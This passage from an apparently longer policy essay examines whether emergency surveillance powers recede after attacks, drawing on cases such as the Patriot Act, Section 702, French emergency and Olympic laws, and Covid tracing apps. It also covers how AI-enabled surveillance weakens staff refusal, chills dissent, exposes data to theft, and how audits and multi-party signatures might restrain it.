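The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replies that a technology's danger depends on what other technologies people have. A cheap way to make viruses is much less dangerous if vaccines or protective equipment are even cheaper, and easily made nuclear weapons would be less dangerous if buildings could resist explosions. He assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one such antidote. If so, faster progress shortens the wait between a dangerous technology and its antidote. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year, a five-year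 wait carries a 41 per cent risk, and a wait of two and a half years carries a 23 per cent risk.

Nielsen makes a similar point about combinations, noting that fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building regulations. But he does not conclude that an antidote always exists. He takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that scientists should pursue all basic research openly and aggressively forever, and to ask whether surveillance could be made safe.

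Most of Tabarrok's argument depends on his assumption, which he does not show to be true. Even if an antidote is invented, it still has to be used. A defence may have to work everywhere, all the time, because an attacker needs a dangerous technology to work only once. But Bostrom's general remedy also has to work nearly every time, and Tabarrok argues that a state powerful enough to apply it would itself be a catastrophic risk.

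### Does AI help the defenders more?

AI could cancel out the benefit of better defences by increasing the number of attempts. If it raised the number from 8 to 80 a year while defences made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the authorities would again have to stop 99.87 per cent of them. But if there were only one attempt a year and defences cut the chance of success a hundredfold, the risk over ten years would be just under 10 per cent even if the authorities stopped none.

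Protection could replace mass surveillance if attempted attacks stayed rare and defences covered nearly every method an attacker might choose before those methods became widely available. If attempts became common, either the defences would have to be much stronger or the police would still have to stop most attackers.

In software, AI probably strengthens the case for relying on defence, because developers can use the same ability as attackers to find flaws first, and a repair can reach millions of computers in hours. AI currently weakens that case in biology. Better models may help an attacker within months and may design a vaccine just as quickly, but they cannot yet install filters and lamps in millions of buildings. A frightened government could start reading everyone's messages long before it finished installing them.

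## Whether emergency surveillance powers recede after an attack

A government that starts reading everyone's messages after an attack will probably call the measure temporary. Whether it stops depends partly on how long people stay frightened and partly on who has a reason by then to keep the system running.

### Why support rises and how fast it fades

Fear of terrorism makes people more willing to give up civil liberties. In experiments described in *Democracy at Risk* (2009), Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister gave some participants news about terrorist threats and others news on different subjects. Those who saw the terrorism news were more willing to restrict liberties. A real attack had a similar effect in Britain, where a national survey was under way when bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005. Bozzoli and Müller (2011) found that people interviewed after the bombings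 were more willing to trade liberty for security than those interviewed before.

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, surveyed Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks. People who felt more threatened were generally willing to give up more civil liberties, but those who distrusted the government were reluctant even when they felt threatened.

Much of the extra support disappears within a year. In January 2002, 47 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the government should take all necessary steps against terrorism even if it violated their basic civil liberties. That figure fell to 33 per cent by September and 25 per cent by 2011. Harris polls suggest that the decline depends on the type of surveillance. Support for more monitoring of mobile phones and email fell from 54 per cent just after the attacks to under 40 per cent by 2005, while support for more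 street cameras stayed at about 60 per cent.

Public support for anti-terrorism powers can also return quickly. In 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, Pew found that 47 per cent of Americans thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting liberties, while 35 per cent thought they had not gone far enough to protect the country. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, the first figure had fallen to 28 per cent and the second had risen to 56 per cent. Pew surveyed different people each time, so the polls show the change in overall opinion but not which individuals changed their minds.

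Officials have reasons to stay cautious for longer than the public does. People will blame them if they end a programme and an attack follows, even if the programme would not have helped, but hardly anybody will notice if they keep a useless one. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the US Justice Department office that advises the president on the law, describes this pressure in *The Terror Presidency* (2007). He writes that officials read new threat reports every day and knew what a later inquiry would ask them.

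After an attack, governments tend to turn to proposals they already have. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress could pass such a long law so quickly partly because the Justice Department had wanted some of the powers in it for years, including some that Congress had declined to grant after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

### Gradual drift and sudden shock

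Of Bostrom's two political routes to near-total monitoring, the sudden shock fits this pattern better. But he thinks the will to take strong preventive action may never appear without spectacular warning attacks. He points out that both superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. A danger that experts find convincing may therefore do less to expand surveillance than a smaller one that people have seen on television.

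Surveillance can also expand through gradual drift, without an attack. The American number-plate camera company Flock began in 2017, after police told the engineer Garrett Langley that they could do nothing about car break-ins near his home without the burglars' plate numbers. *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* (Chatellier, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, puts the network at 120,000 cameras. Cases of misuse multiplied in 2026 and some customers ended their contracts, so gradual expansion can also be reversed.

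An attack usually leads to a named law, sometimes with an expiry date, that opponents can try to repeal. When surveillance grows gradually through thousands of separate purchases, there is no single law to repeal. A government that panics after an attack can also take over equipment acquired gradually, such as cameras that towns bought to catch car thieves.

Bostrom's proposal to build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused would make this even easier. He quotes a warning that such a system, once established, "would be difficult to dismantle".

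### The ratchet

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, gives the best-known account of why emergency powers outlast emergencies. Higgs studied how the US government grew through two world wars and the Great Depression. It expanded sharply in each crisis and shrank afterwards, but it stayed larger than it would have been if its earlier growth had continued. This pattern is called a ratchet, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn only one way.

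Higgs wrote mainly about economic powers such as taxes and price controls. Applied to surveillance, the process would work like this:

1. After an attack, the legislature grants a power that it would have refused before.
2. Agencies hire staff and sign contracts to use the power. These people now have jobs and income to lose if it ends.
3. When the power comes up for renewal, the agencies know far more about it than the legislators do. Renewal becomes routine, and the public gets used to the power.
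4. Officials find other uses for it, such as drug cases or immigration, and each use brings new supporters.
5. When the next attack comes, the government asks for additions to what it already has.

A wartime law can also go unused until someone finds a purpose for it. In 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for use against Germany.

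The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet theory in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They point out that American governments gave up many emergency measures. Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court), the prosecution of critics of the First World War and the internment of Japanese Americans all ended, and civil liberties later became stronger than before. Posner and Vermeule also see no clear reason why voters, legislators and courts would leave a measure in place once it no longer does any good.

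Surveillance has receded too. In the 1970s a Senate investigation led by Frank Church exposed decades of spying on Americans. Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get court orders for wiretaps it had previously carried out on its own authority.

Most of Posner and Vermeule's examples, though, come from wars that had a clear end and from measures whose victims knew what had happened to them. No peace treaty can end a campaign against terrorism, and people can't easily sue over surveillance they don't know about.

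The two sides could agree on how much surveillance power remained after one crisis and still disagree about how much will accumulate over later ones. Suppose each crisis adds 100 units of power and 30 are left when the next one begins. If those 30 are permanent, ten crises leave 300 units. If all powers, old and new, shrink by 70 per cent between crises, the amount left before each new crisis never exceeds 43. Both patterns leave 30 units after the first crisis, so distinguishing them requires observing several crises.

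A good test would list every power a government obtained in an emergency, including forgotten ones, and track both the law and its use for decades. It would also compare that government with those of similar countries that suffered no attack, because cheaper technology would have increased surveillance anyway. The cases below are well known and come from a few rich countries, so they can show whether the steps of the ratchet occur, but not how often.

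| Power | What ended | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 temporary surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act (2001) | Two lapsed in 2020 | 14, permanent since 2006 |
| Bulk collection of US phone records (2001) | Bulk collection in 2015, and its narrower replacement in 2019 | Requests for the records of particular suspects |
| Section 702 (2008) | The law itself, in June 2026 | Collection under a court approval that runs to March 2027 |
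| French state of emergency (2015) | The emergency, in November 2017 | Milder forms of its main powers, permanent since 2021 |
| French algorithmic video surveillance (2023) | The first trial, in March 2025 | A longer trial covering more places, until 2030 |
| Covid contact-tracing apps (2020) | Most apps, by 2023 | Very little |

### The Patriot Act and phone records

Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly at the deadline, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. By then, Gallup was finding far less support for sacrificing liberties than in early 2002, so public fear alone does not explain the decision.

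The other two provisions covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and demands for business records. Congress repeatedly extended them, together with a 2004 provision for monitoring foreign "lone wolf" suspects with no link to a terrorist group. Officials acknowledged never having used the lone-wolf provision but kept asking Congress to renew it. All three lapsed in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto.

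Police have also used one of the permanent powers far beyond its original justification. The Patriot Act lets them search a home and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2013, police made 11,129 requests for such warrants or extensions, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Most concerned drugs, and only 51 concerned terrorism. Congress had passed the Act in response to a terrorist attack but never limited these searches to terrorism, so the police were not breaking the law.

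The bulk collection of phone records did end, although expiry dates did little to limit it for most of the time it ran. Schneier and Cohn recount in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026) that it began in 2001 on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government secretly moved its legal basis to the Patriot Act's business records provision. Congress then renewed that provision several times while the public and many legislators did not know what it was being used for. The government confirmed the programme only after Snowden's disclosures in 2013. A federal appeals court rejected the legal basis in May 2015, and a few weeks later Congress replaced the programme through the USA Freedom Act.

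This case supports Posner and Vermeule in one respect, because courts and legislators did act once they had the facts. But that took 14 years and an illegal leak. The independent reviewers had also found that the programme had achieved little, which made it easier to give up.

Schneier and Cohn, who have both campaigned against mass surveillance for many years, argue that it has kept growing overall despite such reforms and is now routine in ordinary policing and immigration enforcement. Much of the growth they describe came from private companies and cheaper technology, so the attacks of 2001 cannot account for all of it.

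### The lapse of Section 702

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to give a legal basis to part of the president's secret post-2001 surveillance, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The number of foreign targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 renewal also extended the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international drug trade.

Congress passed only two short extensions of Section 702 in spring 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*. The law lapsed on 12 June for the first time since 2008, as EPIC had predicted the day before in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

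Sledge (2026) writes in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Some Republicans were also uneasy. McDaniel (2026) quotes John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, as saying, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (director of national intelligence). Nobody had concluded that foreign threats were over. In both 2020 and 2026, distrust of the people using the powers did more to end them than a decline in the threat, which fits what Davis and Silver found among the public.

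The lapse had almost no immediate effect on surveillance, because the existing court approval reportedly runs until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that phone and internet companies must still comply until then, and that the surveillance court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. When an earlier version of the law expired in 2008, the court ruled that it could still enforce orders it had issued before then.

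If Congress does nothing by March, the government's surveillance powers will narrow, because it will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But six days before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

Intelligence agency leaders wrote to Congress in November asking it to restore the law. More than 25 civil society groups wrote to oppose adding it to the annual defence bill, and asked Congress to require warrants for searches of Americans' messages. Congress had not settled the question by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the website anoni.net. The groups have a reason to wait, because Democrats take control of both chambers in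 January. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

The FBI's searches for Americans' information under the programme fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, after the FBI tightened its internal approval rules and Congress wrote such rules into law. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, a 34 per cent increase that the government's own report calls slight. The FBI kept its power to search even as its use of that power fell by over 90 per cent, and it can increase its searches again without new authority from Congress.

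### France after the Paris attacks

On the night of 13 November 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President Hollande declared a state of emergency. It let the authorities search homes and confine people to a particular place without first asking a judge. Within two weeks they had used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN conference in Paris.

Parliament extended the emergency six times. The fourth extension shows how hard it can be for a leader to give up such powers. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months.

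The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new anti-terrorism law put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Police now needed a judge's approval to search a home. The interior minister could still forbid someone to leave their municipality and make them report to the police daily, but could no longer confine them to their home for much of the day. These orders could last no more than 12 months in total. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

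The result fits Higgs's description closely. France gave up the harshest emergency measures but kept other powers it had not had before the attacks, and these became a starting point for new ones. LDH's *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), an analysis by France's human rights league, objects to a proposed ban on attending large events that would extend to people not already under an individual surveillance order.

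Parliament had also allowed intelligence services in 2015 to run algorithms on internet and phone traffic data as an experiment. In the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), the opposition deputy Ugo Bernalicis said that reviews had found the experiment met none of its operational aims, and that the government had replied that the algorithms needed more data. The interior minister interrupted to say that people in the field thought the algorithms worked. By then parliament had made the system permanent and extended it to web addresses.

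### Cameras for the Olympics

France's use of AI to analyse video began with a 2023 law for the Paris Olympics. On a trial basis, the law allowed software to examine footage from large events for signs of danger, such as abandoned objects or sudden crowd movements, but it prohibited facial recognition. Legislators seemed to want a short trial. *Amendement n° CL400*, by Rudigoz, Gouffier Valente and colleagues, brought the proposed end date forward from June 2025 to December 2024. The final law set it at 31 March 2025.

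The government then tried to extend the trial to the end of 2027 through a transport security bill, as the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)* shows. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French group that campaigns against surveillance, notes that the Constitutional Council found no link, even an indirect one, between the extension and the rest of the bill. The Council blocked the extension in April 2025 but did not rule against the technology. Parliament later adopted the same end date in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics, although that date falls two years before those Games.

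A law called RIPOST, which the Constitutional Council upheld almost in full in the summer of 2026, extended the trial to 2030. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), it also allows the software around public buildings and other places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, as well as at events. Officials can authorise this for up to three months and renew the authorisation for as long as the threat persists. The law also lets police keep number-plate records for a year. Intelligence services can analyse these records with algorithms, which Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes as in effect a new intelligence technique.

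Parliament has not accepted every new purpose. At first reading, the Assemblée nationale, its lower house, approved a bill that would let shops use similar software against theft. But when a deputy tried to add this use to the RIPOST law, a committee of both houses removed it.

France suffered no new attack on the scale of Paris or Nice between the 2023 law and the 2026 one. The government used the Olympics as a reason to start the surveillance, then prolonged it through a series of modest extensions, which is closer to Bostrom's gradual drift than to his sudden shock. An evaluation committee had criticised the software's usefulness before the extensions, which suggests that disappointing results don't prevent an extension if the government can present the next period as another trial.

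### Contact-tracing apps

The Covid pandemic killed millions of people and led governments to track infections through mobile phones. Most of these systems did not last, so emergencies do not always leave surveillance behind.

In the contact-tracing design that Apple and Google offered to health authorities in 2020, phones near each other exchanged random codes by Bluetooth and kept them for about 14 days. If somebody tested positive, other phones could check whether they had been near that person's phone. No central database recorded who had met whom, so the authorities had no collection of contacts to search for other purposes. Britain closed its app in April 2023, and Germany suspended its app that June.

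Covid-19 contact-tracing apps lacked several of the conditions that keep emergency surveillance in place after a crisis. Their use was mostly voluntary, Apple and Google controlled the underlying system, and no police force depended on it. The apps also became pointless once governments stopped asking people to isolate.

Police did try to use the data where it was more useful to them. Singapore's government had promised to use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, and the government later shut the system down and deleted most of the data. In Israel, the security service Shin Bet traced infected people with a phone-tracking system it had built to fight terrorism. The Supreme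 Court restricted this use in 2021. The government briefly revived the tracing that November for the Omicron variant, then ended it, but Shin Bet kept its original system.

The apps therefore show mainly that not every emergency tool becomes permanent. After a biological attack carried out with AI's help, the outbreak might end, but the model the attacker used would still exist, perhaps on thousands of computers, and other people could try the same thing. As with terrorism, and unlike with Covid, the government would have no obvious point at which to give up its emergency powers.

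### What AI changes

Emergency surveillance powers used to have less effect when agencies lacked the staff to use what they had collected. Stored data can now become more revealing without any new law, through uses that the legislators who approved its collection did not vote on. A recording that nobody had time to listen to in 2015 can be searched today, and a better model may find more in it in 2030.

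AI also makes it cheaper to use surveillance data for new purposes. A small model can reread old messages at little cost, and an agency that has already converted them into embeddings could search them for even less. Under the older methods, anyone who wanted to search a terrorism database for tax evaders or protesters had to find analysts to do the work, which gave managers a reason to refuse that was unrelated to civil liberties.

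Fewer people would also be in a position to object. The US Army used about 1,500 agents to watch Vietnam-era protesters. This surveillance became public in 1970 because Christopher Pyle, a former army captain, wrote about it and persuaded many former agents to talk. If each person working on an abusive programme had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 78 per cent with 1,500 staff and about 5 per cent with 50. Real chances are not independent or equal, and Snowden showed that a single person with wide access can reveal a great deal, but a programme that needs few people still gives outsiders fewer chances to learn of it.

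AI may make emergency surveillance powers easier to end in some ways. If it lets an agency run a programme with few staff and contractors, fewer people's jobs depend on renewal. Software could also check the written reason for every search the agency makes, whereas human auditors can read only a sample, but the agency would have to give an independent body access to the records. However, low running costs remove one of the most common reasons for closing a programme that achieves little.

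### Expiry dates, reviews and deletion

Surveillance powers have rarely lapsed at their first expiry date. Congress made 14 of the 16 temporary Patriot Act provisions permanent, and France did the same with the main powers in its 2017 law. Britain's parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, eight days after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people. Successive versions of the act remained in force until a permanent law replaced it in 2000.

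Deadlines have been more useful as bargaining power. The USA Freedom Act passed in June 2015, a day after the business-records provision had expired, and the 2024 deadline for Section 702 gave Congress an occasion to tighten the FBI's rules. Deadlines work less well when legislators can only accept or reject a bill. The Brennan Center complains that congressional leaders repeatedly offered Section 702 renewals that nobody could amend, while supporters warned that surveillance would "go dark". Collection could in fact continue after the law lapsed, so opponents could let it lapse without risking a sudden loss of intelligence. That grace period weakened the deadline, but it may also be why Congress was willing to miss it.

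**Independent reviews** have changed policy when accompanied by other pressure. The American oversight board rejected the case for collecting phone records in bulk in January 2014. Congress ended the programme the following year, after an appeals court had also ruled against it and as a deadline approached. The French evaluation committee's review was not accompanied by similar pressure, and parliament extended the video trial anyway. In both countries, reviewers could establish that a power was not working but could not end it themselves.

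Forced deletion has the most lasting effect, because a later government can resume collection but cannot search records that no longer exist. Norway's public health institute stopped its first contact-tracing app in June 2020 and deleted the data after the data protection authority objected that the app intruded too much on privacy. In 2018 the NSA began deleting the phone records it had collected since 2015, because companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive.

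Outsiders need a way to check that an agency has deleted the data, and the agency may have already shared copies or written reports based on it. A deletion rule would also have to cover any AI model trained on the data.

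## How cheap surveillance becomes a danger itself

A surveillance system can do serious harm even if it never catches a terrorist. A government can use it against opponents, ordinary people can become afraid to read or speak freely, and a hacker or a future ruler can get hold of the data. AI increases these dangers mainly by doing work that used to require many people.

### Fewer people who could refuse

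Amodei writes that today's autocracies can only be so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to be inhumane beyond a certain point. An autocracy that relied on AI would not have this limit. He also worries that democracies' safeguards against using the army and intelligence agencies on their own citizens might fail if only a few people had to take part.

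The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that automated forces would have followed their orders in South Korea in December 2024, when human soldiers held back. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and legislators barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers didn't fire. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he pointed it at her but backed down after she asked whether he was ashamed of himself. Within hours, the legislators voted to end martial law.

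Surveillance staff rarely face such an obvious choice. An analyst who compiles a list of protesters may never learn what happens to them. But analysts can still resign, work slowly or talk to a journalist, and automating their work removes these checks too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* extends the argument to other workers, whose strikes and civil disobedience might not stop a coup if AI could replace them.

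AI may already be reducing the number of police a government needs. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that a year after buying facial-recognition AI, Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

However, people often obey. The Stasi spied on East Germans for almost 40 years, even though it needed a huge staff to do so. A large staff restrains a government only if enough of them would refuse. Suppose an operation needs at least 80 per cent of its staff to cooperate, and each person decides independently.

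| Chance that each person obeys | Chance the operation goes ahead with 100 staff | With 5 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 53% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 92% |

A large staff is a strong check on a government when an order would shock enough of them into refusing, and a government that replaces most of them with AI removes that check. The loss matters most for extreme orders, such as firing on a crowd or arresting the opposition, because a large staff is hardly a check on orders that nearly everybody would obey. People also influence each other's decisions to obey or refuse, and a leader who needs only five people can choose the five most loyal.

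Developers could also train AI models to refuse such orders. But anyone with a model's files can often undo this training, whereas a government has no comparably quick way to change a soldier's conscience.

### Fewer protests

Researchers can't tell whether surveillance AI suppresses dissent just by comparing places with more and less of the technology, because police buy more where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues found this pattern in China by combining news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. Places with more unrest in one quarter bought more AI in the next.

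To get around this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, whether people in other places protest on the same day depends partly on their local weather, such as thunder and rain. The researchers estimated how much unrest increased in weather that made it more likely, then checked whether the increase was smaller where the police already had more AI.

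It was about a quarter smaller for each increase in AI of one standard deviation, a measure of how much places typically differ. The reduction was more than half for AI and high-resolution cameras together. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result is less likely to simply reflect better local government.

The evidence is good but not conclusive. In two of the four calculations for AI alone, the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. In average weather, places with more AI and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because places with frequent protests buy more of both. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the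 restrictions within weeks.

Much of the unrest in the study was ordinary politics, such as demonstrations, demands for new policies and threats of a boycott. Even a slightly higher risk of punishment may stop someone with a job and a family from taking part, though it would not deter an attacker who expects to die.

Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*. Many former protesters said that police had arrested them just before major public holidays, before any protest had begun.

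A democratic government might not need new laws to arrest people for political reasons. Tokson points out that US police can arrest people for minor offences, and that constant monitoring could catch almost everyone speeding or jaywalking at some point. Officials could then choose whom to arrest.

Beraja and colleagues found that political repression also helped the AI industry grow. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

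### What the Stasi left behind

Surveillance can continue to affect people after it ends. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied the effects of Stasi informers after German reunification in 1990. The Stasi's district offices strongly influenced how many informers worked in each area, while East Germany's central government made almost all other policy. The researchers could therefore compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which had nearly the same policies but different numbers of informers.

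By one estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in informers per inhabitant, or over a third of the average, reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations, along with people's interest in politics and their intention to vote. It also lowered their earnings by €84 a month and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

The estimated effects were larger when Lichter and colleagues compared counties that had belonged to the same province before the Nazis took power. This makes it less likely that the effects reflect older cultural differences across district borders.

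The implications for AI are less clear. Stasi informers were friends, neighbours and colleagues, so people had good reason to distrust one another. Software can read everyone's messages without anyone betraying a friend, so it might do less damage to trust between people, but it could damage trust in the government just as much.

### Reading and speaking less freely

People may also change their behaviour when they only suspect that somebody is watching. In 2016 the legal scholar Jon Penney published a study of Wikipedia readership before and after Snowden's disclosures about the NSA in June 2013. It covered 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. Average monthly views fell by about 20 per cent after the disclosures. Views had been rising beforehand and then began to decline, while articles on less sensitive subjects showed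 no similar change.

The decline looks like self-censorship, but other factors may explain part of it. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some decline was likely by the summer anyway. Wikipedia's public view counts at the time also generally left out visits from phones, so the counts would have fallen as more readers switched to phones, even if people were reading just as much. That switch would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one.

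A separate study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. This second source of data makes it more likely that the effect was real, but not that it was as large as 20 per cent. Neither study can show who stopped reading, but some may have been students or journalists with good reasons to learn about terrorism.

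In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), Penney and Schneier argue that AI will greatly increase self-censorship. They think the effect is stronger when surveillance is personal, comes from an authority and leaves people unsure what will get them into trouble. AI could recognise someone dropping litter, add it to an official record and fine them immediately. They describe cameras in Beijing that recognised a man who had failed to repay his loans. A large screen at a junction then showed his face, name and ID number, with a message that he was untrustworthy.

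Penney and Schneier worry most about the effect on social progress. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once illegal and widely considered immoral. People who broke these rules gradually persuaded others that the behaviour was acceptable, and the law changed later. Penney and Schneier write that "social progress becomes impossible" if AI prevents such rule-breaking.

Heavy surveillance may leave room for reform while making it depend much more on what the people in power want. East Germany, one of the most closely watched societies in history, decriminalised sex between men in 1968, a year before West Germany did. But its government made that decision from above, and the Stasi later spied on the gay groups that formed in the 1980s.

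### Stolen data

Hackers have already broken into systems that governments use for surveillance. CALEA, a 1994 US law, requires phone companies to enable the authorities to tap calls. In 2024 the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon compromised the systems that AT&T and Verizon used for this purpose, according to a commentator quoted in CPO Magazine.

In February 2026 the FBI opened an inquiry into abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that the intruders used the infrastructure of an internet provider's supplier to get past the FBI's security. The network held surveillance data and personal information about people under investigation. Malwarebytes' *Hackers may have breached FBI wiretap network via supply chain* (2026) adds that it stores the numbers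 of incoming and outgoing calls on monitored phones. The Justice Department's notice to Congress did not identify the intruders or the data they might have taken.

A foreign government could use such data to learn which of its spies the FBI had discovered. A plotter could also use it to learn that the police were coming, much as Aum Shinrikyo learned of the raid planned for March 1995.

In September a group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for stealing FBI data that revealed which employees work on subjects such as China, Russia and electronic surveillance (DiMolfetta, *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance*, 2026). In November the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its national crime database (SecurityWeek, *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database*, 2026). On 4 December *The New York Times* reported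 that hackers tied to China were probably behind several recent breaches, including of sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the report as saying that the hackers used an advanced AI hacking tool.

None of these systems held everyone's private messages. A database that did would be a far more valuable target, and the agencies responsible for it would face attackers with similar AI tools.

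An agency could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers find them. It could also store less data, for instance by screening messages on people's phones and collecting only the suspicious ones. But hackers could then attack the screening software, which would be on everyone's phone. The damage from stolen surveillance data is also harder to undo than that from an ordinary cyberattack, because replacing faulty software does not make the records of someone's private life secret again.

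### Inherited data

Someone can also take over surveillance data without hacking anything. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register that recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to help find Jews. They and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the country, a much higher share than in Belgium or France, though historians give several other reasons for the difference.

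An election or a coup can also put a surveillance system under new control. If an abusive government has an independent 1 per cent chance of taking power each year, the chance of this happening within 50 years is about 40 per cent. The officials who build the system may be trustworthy, but they can't choose everyone who will run it later. Legal limits help only as long as the new government obeys them, and an existing database leaves opponents less time to resist.

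### How AI could make surveillance safer

AI could also reduce some of these dangers. If software filters out harmless messages, analysts won't learn about the affairs or illnesses mentioned in them.

Sniffer dogs offer a similar kind of privacy. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court held that having a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, partly because the sniff reveals only whether the bag contains illegal drugs. But while nobody can retrain a drug dog to detect disloyalty, an official could tell a language model to look for it by changing a sentence in the model's instructions.

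AI could also monitor the people who use the system, as Bostrom proposes. Schneier on Security (2026) mentions over a dozen cases in which US police officers used Flock cameras to stalk people. Software could detect when an officer looks up the same car every evening without an open case involving its owner.

Police who search Flock's data already have to record their purpose, but *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that they often write something so vague that audits are useless. An AI auditor could reject a vague reason immediately, ask for a case number and compare it with police records. A dishonest officer could still invent a plausible reason, but would find it harder to fake a case that matches those records.

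Automated checks might also be more thorough than hurried human ones. The same study cites investigative reports that Israeli analysts spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, and checked only that the person was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria in international law and its own rules. If the reports are right, the human review provided almost no protection.

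These tools could work well against a police officer who cannot change the audit software, but are much less reliable against a minister or president who can order someone to change it.

### Checks that could restrain the person in charge

Automated oversight can restrain whoever controls a surveillance system only if that person cannot change what the system looks for without others finding out and being able to stop the change.

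One safeguard would be to require several institutions to approve new instructions with digital signatures. Suppose three of five institutions must sign, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving in to an abusive president. The chance that at least three give in is about 0.9 per cent. But if the president appoints the heads of all five, they may all give in together, and the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Collecting three signatures would also take time, and Bostrom fears that a government may have only hours to respond to a new danger.

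The system would also need a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. Each entry could include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry would make the later codes wrong. If courts or newspapers regularly received the latest code, they could detect the change. But the log would not show searches that somebody ran on a separate copy of the data. Outsiders can use special chips to verify which program a computer is running, but not whether the government has other computers.

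The auditing software would have to be independent too. If the agency supplied it, the agency could weaken it, and if it used the same model as the surveillance system, it might miss that model's mistakes.

Even a perfect audit has no effect unless someone can act on its findings. The American oversight board that reviews Section 702 had only one member left in 2026, and Russia's biometric data law exempts intelligence and law enforcement agencies from its restrictions. Overseers would need access to the system, the legal power to shut it down, and protection from dismissal by the people they investigate.

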